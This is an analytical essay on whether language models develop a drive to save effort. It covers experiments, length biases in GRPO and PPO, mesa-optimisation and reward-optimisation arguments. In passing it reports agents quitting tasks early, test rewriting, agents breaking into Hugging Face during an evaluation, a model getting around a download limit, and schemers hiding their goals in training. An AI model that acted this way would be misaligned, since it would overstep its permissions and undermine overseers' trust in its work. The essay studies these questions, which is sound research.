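Before running any of these tests, an investigator has to know that the model could have done more. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) developed a way to separate unwillingness from inability. They gave eight models jobs in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one job, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could learn a block's height only by measuring it, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging repeated measurements reduces this error. For a block 8 cm high, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average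 of 16 by 0.2 cm.

The experimenters also recorded how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block when it had nothing else to do. From this they calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully while building, and gave it the score

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a model's towers would average 15 cm if it picked blocks at random and 17 cm if it fully used its measuring ability, and they actually average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness (GD) score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has.

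Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only a step in a larger job, and most built worse towers than they could have. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The larger job's length did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

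This is good evidence that these models did less than they could, but much weaker evidence that they are averse to thinking, because several models used their full ability on another task that takes thought but no measuring. That task gave them the blocks' heights and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The method also relies on a model trying its hardest when it has only one block to measure. If it doesn't, the calculation underestimates its ability and its score comes out too high.

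Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would work against careful measuring. The models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and they left out reasoning models because these often invented the simulator's replies.

### A price for effort

A model that takes the shorter of two equally good options may have no more than a habit for breaking ties. An experimenter can rule this out by measuring how much reward the model will give up to avoid work, as Westbrook and colleagues did with people. If the model's price for effort is constant, it values an option at

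V = R − k × n

where R is the reward in points, n is the work in thousands of tokens and k is the price per thousand. Suppose a model chooses equally often between 8 points for 1,000 tokens of work and 10 points for 5,000. It wants 2 more points for 4,000 more tokens, so k is 0.5. It should then want 12 points for a job of 9,000 tokens. If it accepts 10 points for that job as readily as for the job of 5,000, it is responding to the fact that one option is longer and not to how much longer it is.

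The low-effort and high-effort options must carry the same chance of success, since otherwise the model may be choosing the easier one to avoid mistakes. Unused tokens must also have no use elsewhere, or the model may be managing a token budget.

Choosing a reward to offer the model is harder. During training, a reward changes the model's weights, but a reward promised in a prompt usually doesn't arrive. Promises of money made no difference to how well 23 models from three providers did on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. In the experiments by Nahum and colleagues, threats to take money away had a stronger effect than promises of money in four of five models, and the threats made answers longer. People also tend to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so imitation of human writing explains this pattern at least as well as a desire for money does.

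Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they preferred as rewards for good work. They first had seven models make many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or carrying out different policies. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94% of its further choices, so the preferences were consistent. They then had each model write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. The outcome was high in the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

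| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to try hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is no better than chance, and the preferred outcome had no clear benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A plain instruction to try hard improved the texts in 25 of the 28, so the lack of benefit wasn't because the models were already writing as well as they could. The judges may have partly rewarded length, since the instruction made the technical reports about 66 words longer on average, but the instruction also improved the fluency of the translations.

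A preference that shows up in a model's choices may therefore not make it work harder. However, Zhou and Ackerman offered preferred outcomes rather than preferred tasks, and they measured quality rather than how much work a model would accept. A task that the model chooses to do might be a better reward. Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would call for such texts. Nearly all the models chose to answer these "leisure" questions over actual questions from people. An experimenter could offer a leisure question as a reward and see how many Roman numerals a model will convert to get it. If the model accepts fewer numerals when each one takes more tokens, the experiment would begin to measure how much effort the model will exchange for the reward.

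### Different tasks and different measures

A general drive to save effort should appear in many kinds of work. Tedium aversion fails this test, because the models chose the shorter version of a task less often when the task was creative. In the block experiments, the models' savings were also clearer in measuring than in thinking. These results suggest narrower preferences, although a general aversion to effort could exist but be too weak to show in tasks that a model favours for other reasons.

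The result can also depend on what an investigator counts. When Sun and colleagues turned off the reasoning of GPT-5.6-luna, the model made about four times as many calls, so it would appear to save effort if measured by reasoning tokens but to waste it if measured by steps. An investigator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one by which the model saved effort. Investigators therefore need to choose their measures beforehand and include total computation among them.

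Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, looked for effort inside the network, in the layers that process each token. For each layer, they took the network's internal state and passed it directly through the last few layers to see what word it would produce and with what confidence. On easy tasks the confidence rose early, and on hard ones it stayed low until late. They summarised this in one number, the refinement area:

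Ω = Σ (1 − C)

Here C is the confidence at a layer, and the sum runs over the later layers, where confidence rises steadily. If four layers have confidences of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, Ω is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.5. If the confidences are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, Ω is 0.4. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, Ω was 1.78 on an easy set of programming tasks and 3.05 on a hard one. Lu and colleagues found the same tendency across eight models and eight sets of tasks.

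Ω is described as a measure of cognitive effort, but these networks use the same layers whether Ω is high or low, so a higher value doesn't mean more computation. It is better seen as a sign of difficulty. Ω could still help test whether tedium aversion is partly an aversion to difficulty that a token count misses. If models avoid sorting long lists even when Ω is no higher for sorting than for writing metaphors, this explanation becomes less likely.

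Training can also change Ω. Lu and colleagues found that further training on example answers sometimes lowered Ω on tasks like those in the examples while performance got worse. The trained network became confident too early. Evidence of a drive requires a choice between more work and less. The network had no such choice, so the lower Ω is not evidence of a drive, even though it might look as if the network had stopped trying.

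### Prompts, personas and people who benefit

Language models can play many characters, or personas, and by default they play a helpful assistant. A model may avoid dull work because it is playing an assistant who resembles a bored office worker. To test this, an experimenter could measure how strongly the model avoids effort under the default persona and then under several others, such as a tireless archivist, a careless student and a character with no stated attitude to work.

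The agent started repairs much more often once it was promised partial credit, so a few words can greatly change how much work a model does. But a drive to save effort can vary with the situation, since people also work harder when the work seems worthwhile. An investigator should therefore expect some change, and look for a reluctance to work that remains even when the prompt gives no reason to save effort.

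Who benefits from the work also matters. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B choices between 60 tasks, half of them tedious and half creative. Each task came in versions that differed only in who would benefit: a user, some other person, the model itself or nobody. They estimated the model's utility, or strength of preference, for each beneficiary, controlling for tedium.

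They also trained copies of the model on invented articles and discussions about people who use AI. In one copy's training text, most users want to exploit others. The table shows how much more strongly each model favoured a task that helped the user.

| Compared with a task that benefits | Original model | Copy trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| The model itself | 2.82 | 0.90 |
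| Nobody | 2.94 | 1.40 |

On the usual scale for such utilities, a gap of 1.57 means choosing the user's task about 83% of the time, and a gap of 0.15 means about 54%. The amount of work was the same whoever benefited, so a drive to save effort can't explain these differences. The copy trained on exploitative users also offered less help than the original with harmless requests. So an agent might decline long jobs because it distrusts the people asking, or because it regards the results as useless to anyone. Experiments on effort need to keep the beneficiary the same in both options.

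Models also often recognise that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters less for choices like theirs, because no answer is obviously right and the model has to do the task it picks. This is reasonable for a choice between two lists, but a model offered points for extra work may well infer that the experimenter is looking for diligence.

### Changing the estimate inside the model

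If a model avoids work because of the effort involved, something inside it should represent how much effort each option will take, and changing that representation should change its choice. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment on preference in general.

In one study, researchers had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and worked out how strongly each model favoured each task. They then looked for a pattern that would predict these preferences in the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. For Gemma, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with its preferences for new tasks, and 0.83 when the tasks were on topics left out of the fitting.

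A pattern can predict a network's choices without the network using it to choose, so Gilg and colleagues added the pattern to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% when they subtracted the pattern on that task's words to about 99% when they added it, although the text stayed the same. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

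Much of this carried over to other personas. An evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, but the pattern found in the assistant still predicted them at 0.24. Across six personas, adding and subtracting the pattern moved choices from about 5% to 95% on average. Personas therefore seem to share some machinery for representing preferences, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all of them. A preference for less work that appears only in the assistant may belong to that character, even if the model uses the same machinery for every character.

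To adapt the method to effort, an experimenter would look for a pattern that predicts, before the model starts a task, how many tokens it will use. Raising this pattern for one option should make an effort-averse model choose the other. It should also make the model give a longer estimate when asked how long the task will take, which would confirm that the pattern is an estimate of effort. Long tasks are often dull, so the pattern might represent tedium instead. Including long creative tasks and short dull ones would help separate the two.

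This test could settle why the coding agent quit without trying when it saw 258 errors. If the agent had an internal estimate of the work, lowering that estimate should make it start the repairs. If lowering the estimate changed nothing, the number of errors probably led the agent to quit in some other way, such as through a learned association between long error lists and failure.

### Where the drive came from

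None of the tests so far can show that a drive is self-initiated, because training could have produced both the system's estimate of effort and its tendency to act on that estimate. Testing where the drive came from requires changing the training.

The signalling games are the clearest case of training with no penalty on length, and their networks did not learn to save effort. A similar test of a large model would have to remove the length penalty and also avoid cutting off long answers, failing agents that run out of context or time, and using only problems with short solutions. A stricter test would add a small reward for length. If the model still came to give up reward to save effort, that tendency would be very unlikely to come from the reward.

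Human writing is harder to rule out as the source of a model's reported motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical human or an AI system would be to do each of 60 tasks. Language models' ratings of their own motivation correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI, though the two sets of expectations were almost unrelated. For example, people expected a human to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and an AI not to be, but the models reported high motivation for it. Volunteering there has no obvious use to a model, so it probably learned this answer from human writing.

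That evidence concerns what models report, which may not match what they do. Nahum and colleagues suggest that pre-training may teach models what motivates humans, and that later training may bring them closer to what people expect of AI, but they did not test either idea.

A comparison with the base model would help, but a base model continues whatever text it receives, so its choices depend on that text. It may choose the long list if the text seems to be written by a diligent clerk and the short one if it seems to be written by a tired student. An experimenter would therefore have to vary the text to cover many kinds of writer. Even if the base model showed no aversion to effort on average, it might still be able to imitate writers who hate tedious work, and post-training might have made that character the default.

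### Four matched models

A single experiment could vary the text and the reward together.

1. Prepare two versions of a large body of text. One keeps everything that people say about boredom, laziness and dull work. The other replaces those passages with others of the same length and equally gloomy mood.
2. Train a network from scratch on each version, with the same design and the same order of training.
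3. Make two copies of each network and train them further on the same problems. One copy earns 1 for a correct answer, and the other earns 1 minus a length penalty.
4. Offer the four resulting models the same choices between more and less work at different rewards, and estimate each model's price for effort, k.

| Talk of boredom in the text | Cost on length | What effort aversion in this model would show |
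|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Little by itself, since either source could explain it |
| No | Yes | A length cost can produce the aversion without such text |
| Yes | No | Human text can produce it without a length cost |
| No | No | Neither source is necessary, so the drive may be self-initiated |

The size of k, which measures the aversion, would show how the two sources combine. If k were 0.05 in the model with only a length penalty, 0.02 in the model with only the talk of boredom, 0.07 in the model with both and zero in the model with neither, the effects of the two sources would simply add up. If k were above zero only in the model with both, the aversion would require both sources. If k were 0.02 in all four models, neither source would be responsible, and the most likely explanation would be a cause common to all four. If k were zero in all four, the experiment would not have produced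 the aversion, so it could not show where the aversion comes from.

Kumar and colleagues provide a precedent for the matched text. They built four collections of documents from the same 1,625 scenarios, changing only the motives of the people who use AI, and trained three copies of the model on each. They used two more collections, about good and bad luck that was nobody's fault, to check whether the mood of the documents explained the results. But they added these documents to a model that had already been trained on a great deal of human writing. The four-model experiment has to exclude some writing from the start of training, which is far more expensive.

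Their results also suggest that the filtering must be thorough. When documents about exploitative users made up just 1% of the training text, models endorsed the documents' claims about users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Those documents repeated one message consistently, so scattered complaints about paperwork might have less effect. Still, a filter that removed most talk of boredom might leave enough for a model to learn from. The filter would also have to catch writing that demonstrates shortcuts without mentioning boredom, such as a solution that leaves steps to the reader.

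The training algorithm might cause effort aversion even in the model with neither source, as rescaling rewards caused the collapse in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The drive would then still be supplied by training, so effort aversion alone would not prove that the drive was self-initiated.

Calling a drive self-initiated also requires positive evidence that the system's own activity produced it. Reinforcement learning could provide this evidence, because a network learns from its own attempts. An experimenter could train twenty copies from the same weights on the same problems. If only three became averse to effort, they could find the attempts after which those three began to differ, replace those attempts with ones from the other seventeen, and repeat the training from that point. If the aversion no longer appeared, the three networks' own attempts had made the difference.

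The agent with the notes would be easier to study. An experimenter could give the same jobs to copies with identical weights and empty notes. If a few began to decline long jobs regularly, the experimenter could transfer their notes to copies that did not, leaving the original agents with none. If the original agents then stopped declining long jobs and the recipients started, the practice came from what the original agents had written. Training would still have supplied the ability to turn experiences into rules, but it may not have supplied this rule.

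### Whether data can explain every result

Even if the model with neither source gives up reward to save effort, a defender of the supply thesis can say that the data supplied the drive. The filter may have missed ironic remarks about meetings, or the network may have generalised from the fact that most sentences are short.

This reply is reasonable as long as it leads to a prediction. If ironic remarks are the source of the aversion, retraining without them should remove it. The same reply can be made to Wang and colleagues' claim that tedium aversion is emergent.

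The reply becomes untestable when the defender insists that some feature of the data must be responsible but does not say which one. Nobody can list every feature of trillions of words, so whenever an experimenter removes a suspected source and the aversion remains, the defender can say that the search was incomplete. Defenders of the strong form of the supply thesis, which holds that there must always be such a source, can answer any apparent counterexample this way.

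Training data help cause everything a network does, since different data would have produced different weights. But data can help cause a drive without supplying it. If a network trained only on arithmetic came to dislike long calculations, the arithmetic would have helped cause that dislike, but would have supplied it only if the examples demonstrated saving effort or rewarded it. Without this distinction, the strong form of the claim, that data supply every drive a network has, would be true by definition.

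Defenders of the strong form could make it testable by using an account of how learning works to rule out particular results in advance, such as effort aversion in a network whose reward favours length and whose data contain no shortcuts. They would then have to give up the strong form if such a result occurred.

The weak form avoids the problem because it covers only the efficiency drives found so far, which investigators can check one at a time. Before an experiment, both sides could agree on a list of possible sources of a drive, such as length penalties, cut-offs, easy problems and human complaints about work, and on how to remove each one. A drive that remained after all these sources were removed would count as an exception until somebody identified its source and showed that the drive disappeared without it.

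Any verdict that a drive is self-initiated is provisional and depends on how well investigators know the training, so a commercial agent with undisclosed rewards can't serve as evidence of such a drive. If a feature of training demonstrates or rewards saving effort, and removing it removes the drive, people who believe the drive is self-initiated can't keep their claim by calling that feature a mere trigger for something the model already had.

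## Whether the objective settles what a model optimises for

Even if every drive to save effort found in models so far came from training, we may not be able to tell from the training objective what a model is trying to do. A drive can also come from the choice of training problems or from the way the algorithm turns rewards into changes to the weights.

Three things can come apart:

- The designer's intention is what the developers want, such as an agent that finishes its jobs without waste.
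- The loss as written is the quantity that the training software lowers.
- The learned goal is what the trained model's behaviour is in fact directed at.

Developers can write an objective that doesn't match what they intended. Training can also produce a model that scores well on the objective but has a different goal.

### A length bias that nobody intended

A developer who gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one usually doesn't intend to influence length, but the GRPO algorithm makes length affect training anyway. Its standard form divides each answer's advantage, A, by the number of tokens in the answer, n. Each token therefore gets a push of A / n, which makes it more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind DLER, identified this division as a source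 of bias. The table gives the push per token for an advantage of 1 or −1.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | −1 | −0.00025 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Correct | 4,000 | +1 | +0.00025 |

Dividing by length gives every answer the same total weight, so each token of the long wrong answer gets only a quarter of the penalty. The formula therefore favours long answers when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds. Liu and colleagues derived the correct update from the expected reward, and it does not include this division.

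They also found the same division in all five open-source PPO (proximal policy optimization) programs they examined, although the published formula for PPO, an older algorithm, doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where dividing by the length does no harm because developers pack text into blocks of one fixed length.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant and also drops the rescaling within each group. They compared it with standard GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer under both methods as the reward rose, but they kept growing after the reward began to level off only under standard GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter under Dr. GRPO. At least some of the growth therefore seems to have come from standard GRPO's division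 by answer length, though researchers had often taken it as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree about the direction of the bias but dispute the explanation. They think dividing by length can't explain the bias on its own, because a longer answer also has more tokens to add up. They point instead to the marker that ends an answer. A negative advantage makes every token of a wrong answer less likely, including the end marker, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point.

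For PPO, they derive an approximate formula for the average loss on an answer:

loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

Here T is the number of tokens, R is the reward minus the model's own estimate of it near the end of the answer, and λ is a setting that developers often fix at 0.95. If R is −0.5, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.01 and one of 4,000 tokens has a loss of 0.0025, so a failed answer has a lower loss if it is longer.

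They then trained the same small reasoning model in several ways, none of which had a length term in the reward.

| Algorithm | Training problems | Reward | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Four that the model never solved | Always −0.5 | Answers grew |
| PPO | Eight that it could sometimes solve | +1 if correct, −0.5 or −1 otherwise | Mean on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965 |
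| GRPO | Four that it never solved | Always 0 | Answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens |

Fatemi and colleagues stress that the loss fell as the answers grew longer in the first run. This is partly because their formula divides by T, the length of the answer. The better evidence is that the answers grew even though no answer could earn a higher reward than another. In the second run, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.2% to 81.0%, and the team had picked a version of the model partly for its short outputs.

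In the third run, every reward was equal, so all the advantages were zero. The only pressure left was a penalty that the developers had included to keep the model close to its original version. Under this penalty, the model's answers shrank to almost nothing, probably because a short answer has less room to drift from the original model.

It is less clear how much the bias matters in ordinary training. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on correct answers, as the theory predicts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as small in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in a related method called GSPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only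 wrong ones, and found the same performance trends after correcting for the bias. So even if the bias explains some of the length, it can't explain all the effects of training.

Dividing by response length slightly favours brevity in a model that succeeds on most of its training problems. This makes the source of a lazy model's habits harder to find, because someone who examined its reward would see no length penalty and might wrongly conclude that the model had become brief on its own.

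### When training finds a different goal

The other gap is between the loss as written and the learned goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. By this they mean a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search for a working design was done by the person who designed it. Similarly, a network can make very few errors without searching for outputs that reduce error.

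If a network does run such a search, its inner standard, which they call the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective. Training picks the weights θ that maximise

E[O_base(π_θ)]

where O_base is the training objective and π_θ is the behaviour of a network with those weights. The network itself picks the behaviour that maximises O_mesa, its inner standard. The first formula responds only to behaviour, so training never directly compares the two standards.

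In their example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Training may even favour the substitute goal, because pursuing it takes less thinking. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To see why she shouldn't stub her toe, she would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain makes the calculation unnecessary. An aversion to mental effort could work in the same way, since a person who dislikes hard thinking doesn't have to calculate how it affects her chance of reproducing.

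The 2019 paper is theoretical, and it says researchers would find it hard to tell whether a given network is an optimiser. But the mismatch doesn't depend on an inner search, because two simple rules can agree on every training task and disagree on a new one.

### Two policies that earn the same reward

Suppose developers train an agent on jobs of 10 to 150 steps and give it 1 point for each finished job. Policy A stops when the job is done. Policy B stops when the job is done or at step 200, whichever comes first.

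| Job | A stops at step | B stops at step | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, in training | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 steps, in training | 150 | 150 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 steps, after training | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 0 |

No training job reaches step 200, so the extra part of B's rule never affects B's behaviour in training, and further rewards on the same jobs can't remove it. Whether the developers end up with A or B depends on something else, such as the habits the model had before this training or which rule is easier for the network to learn.

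If one job in 1,000 took 300 steps, A would average 1 point per job and B would average 0.999. The reward would then favour A, but by so little that training might take a long time to remove the cut-off.

Now suppose that the scoring formula deducts 0.002 points for every step. A and B still tie in training, each earning 0.70 on a job of 150 steps. On the job of 1,000 steps, A finishes and scores 1 − 2, or −1, while B gives up and scores −0.4. An agent that quit immediately would score 0, better than either. The developers presumably want the job done, so A does what they intended but gets the worst score under their formula. This conflict didn't arise in training because all the jobs were short.

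Greenblatt suggests that some agents stop early because they trained on shorter tasks, which would be a gap of this kind. Nobody could tell from the reward alone whether an agent had learned A or B. Investigators would have to give it longer tasks or examine its internal workings.

### Whether a model wants its reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not usually make a model want reward, so the reward formula need not describe the model's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In his view, reward mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people think of something pleasant that the agent must want.

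Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot tidies, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. Later, the robot may work out what the button does. According to Turner, this gives the robot no particular reason to press the button, because nothing has strengthened decisions that aim at the button. If the robot has come to value a tidy room, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so might train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

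Turner argues that training can select agents for getting high reward without producing agents that aim for it. The comparison is with evolution, which selected for the spread of genes, though most people do not make that their aim. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal.

The same reasoning applies to a length penalty, which can strengthen a habit of skipping checks, a preference for short methods or a tendency to avoid large files. Each of these saves effort without being a wish to reduce the penalty.

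Critics have questioned how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, notes that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner added in 2023 that he was discussing algorithms such as PPO, which adjust behaviour directly. A system that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction does aim at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it, because a programmer built it to do so.

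Turner's argument may not cover language models, even though GRPO works much like PPO, because he says he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained language model. Such a model has been trained on a lot of text about exams, graders and rewards. If its reasoning already includes how its answer will be scored, reinforcement learning can strengthen that part along with the rest. Turner allows for this, saying that a system most easily becomes a reward optimiser if it already acts for the sake of reward. He also grants that training on many unrelated tasks might strengthen such reasoning, since the reward may be all that the tasks have in common.

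Cheating by language models doesn't by itself prove that they optimise for reward, though some critics treat it as proof. A coding model that rewrites a failing test might be optimising for the grader's score, or it might only have learned to make tests pass. Telling these apart would require a case in which passing the tests no longer improves the score and the model has that information.

Turner's argument is strongest as a warning against inferring a model's goal from the formula for its training objective. It doesn't rule out that some models learn to aim at reward, and Turner doesn't claim that it does.

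### Fast solutions and simple solutions

A trained network can be economical in two ways. It can use little computation when it runs, or its weights can contain a simple solution. These often conflict. For example, a person who memorises all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers can answer at once but has to remember a large table. Someone who learns long multiplication has only a few short rules to remember but needs several steps for each answer.

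A length penalty favours the table, while a pressure towards simplicity favours the rules. Hubinger and colleagues expect the choice between such pressures to affect whether networks become optimisers. A general method for searching any maze is short to describe but slow to run, so a penalty on complexity should encourage networks to learn such a search, and a penalty on running time should discourage it.

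The usual pressure towards simplicity is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues used it to explain grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to get new ones right. They call the part of a network that carries out one method a circuit, and a circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but a general method does not. With enough examples, the general method is therefore more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network to it.

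This kind of efficiency saves no cognitive effort, because the network runs the same layers for each answer before and after the change. When someone says that training makes networks efficient, they could mean smaller weights or fewer steps, so it helps to ask which.

A pressure towards simplicity could also favour policy A over policy B, even though their rewards are equal, because "stop when the job is done" is a shorter rule than one with an added limit of 200 steps. But a rule that is short in English may not be simple for a network.

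### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

Debates in 2026 about misbehaving models produced another useful distinction, between reflexes and flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex is a fixed response that reward has strengthened and that continues whether or not it still leads to reward. A model that pursues reward flexibly works out what would score well in the present case, and changes course when the evidence changes.

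A chatbot's verbal habits are a good example of reflexes. A chatbot may agree with a user that one of its stock phrases is irritating, explain why, and then use the phrase again in its next reply. If it were adjusting its words to win approval, it should have dropped the phrase.

One can run the same kind of test on an agent that stops at step 200 by telling it that only finished jobs count and that extra steps carry no penalty. If stopping is a reflex, the agent should still stop at step 200. If it is pursuing a score, it should carry on, and stop early only on jobs where stopping seems to improve its score.

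Reports on current models contain evidence of both reflex and goal pursuit. Greenblatt's agents often stopped early whatever he told them, which looks like a reflex, although he thinks they were trying to appear successful. The agent that faced 258 type errors began repairs far more often when the prompt promised partial credit, which looks more like pursuit. A model may do both, depending on whether a situation resembles a test. The distinction may also be unclear, because many reflexes, each set off by a different cue, could together look much like flexible pursuit.

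*We need to RL less* (2026), a forum post, argues that heavy reinforcement learning replaces a model's other drives with an obsession over the grader's score. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The post says the agents were looking for the answer, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents kept trying new approaches to get a result, which a simple reflex could not explain.

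The post blames the use of training problems at the edge of a model's ability, which the model fails in one attempt but solves in 64. It argues that such problems leave no room for anything except success, so it recommends problems that a model solves in about four attempts. The argument rests on anecdotes and a comparison with schoolchildren under pressure, and nobody has tested the remedy on a frontier model. The remedy might also make models less capable, as a reader objects in the comments.

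Pursuing a score doesn't necessarily make a model lazy. Another commenter asked Anthropic's Claude Fable how part of a video game worked. The model found no answer online, so it got around a download limit, fetched 84 megabytes of the game's decompiled code and read through it. If training rewards only a finished task, a model can learn to spend enormous effort on a small request.

### Whether effort costs would discourage scheming

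Some researchers hope that pressure to save effort can make models safer. A scheming model behaves well in training so that developers won't change its goals, and plans to seek power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of such a model at about 25% if developers train capable, goal-directed systems by ordinary methods. One of his reasons for comfort is that a schemer has to reason about its training and how to protect its goals, while a model that simply wants to do the task does not. That extra reasoning might harm the schemer's performance in training, and developers might be able to increase this disadvantage on purpose.

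Scheming might reduce the reward only slightly. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, 200 tokens of scheming would lower it by 0.002. But GRPO's rescaling can magnify even a tiny difference in reward, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments. If models always wrote more when they schemed, training could steadily discourage scheming.

However, a length penalty counts only written tokens. A model might do the extra reasoning within its layers, which run for every token anyway. It could also decide once that good behaviour is the best strategy and then follow that rule without working it out again. The penalty might then shorten the reasoning without making scheming less common, and leave less text for people to inspect.

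Hubinger and colleagues argue that a penalty on running time might make inner optimisers less likely to appear. But if one did appear, the penalty could favour a crude substitute goal over the intended one, because a crude goal takes less time to apply. A pressure towards simplicity could also favour a wrong goal, since there are many more wrong goals than right ones, and some of the wrong ones are likely to be simpler.

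The effort involved could therefore plausibly hinder scheming that requires long written reasoning. The argument is much weaker for a capable model that can scheme with little reasoning, the kind that worries people most.

### Whether trained laziness would last

A more ambitious idea is to make AI systems so averse to effort that they wouldn't try to take over anything. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that this would fail. A lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant might do so precisely because he is lazy. A smarter or richer person can also change the world more with the same effort, so laziness limits him less.

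The essay accepts that training could produce a model that talks and acts lazily, and that the laziness could even be partly real, but predicts that it would be shallow. It argues that pushing the world in some direction is a simple and stable structure for a planner, while pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder is a more complicated one. The laziness might therefore disappear as developers trained the model to do harder work, or as the model changed itself.

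This is an argument from simplicity, with the usual weakness that nobody can measure how simple these structures are in a real network. It is also mainly about superintelligence, so evidence from current models can't settle it. Current models do show that a trained tendency to save effort isn't always superficial, since the brevity that Ling and colleagues instilled carried over to harder problems, and Greenblatt's agents resisted instructions to continue. But such a tendency can withstand a prompt much more easily than months of further training that rewards persistence.

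The essay also says that lazy models are less profitable, so companies wouldn't make them. This argument is more convincing for models that leave tasks unfinished than for models that save tokens. Companies already pay to train models to save tokens, since shorter outputs cost them less.

The point about the servant is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Suppose an agent loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens it writes. It loses 0.10 points if it does a job itself in 10,000 tokens, but only 0.002 if it uses 200 tokens to tell another agent to do it. If the penalty doesn't count the other agent's work, an effort-averse agent has a strong reason to delegate, and total computation may go up. Developers could penalise it for the tokens of every agent it starts, but they would have to foresee the other ways of getting work done, such as writing a program or persuading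 a person.

An aversion to one's own effort is very different from a preference for having little effect on the world. Developers who wanted a model to have little effect but trained it to avoid effort would have made a mistake in the objective, and the model could exploit that mistake while remaining just as averse to effort.
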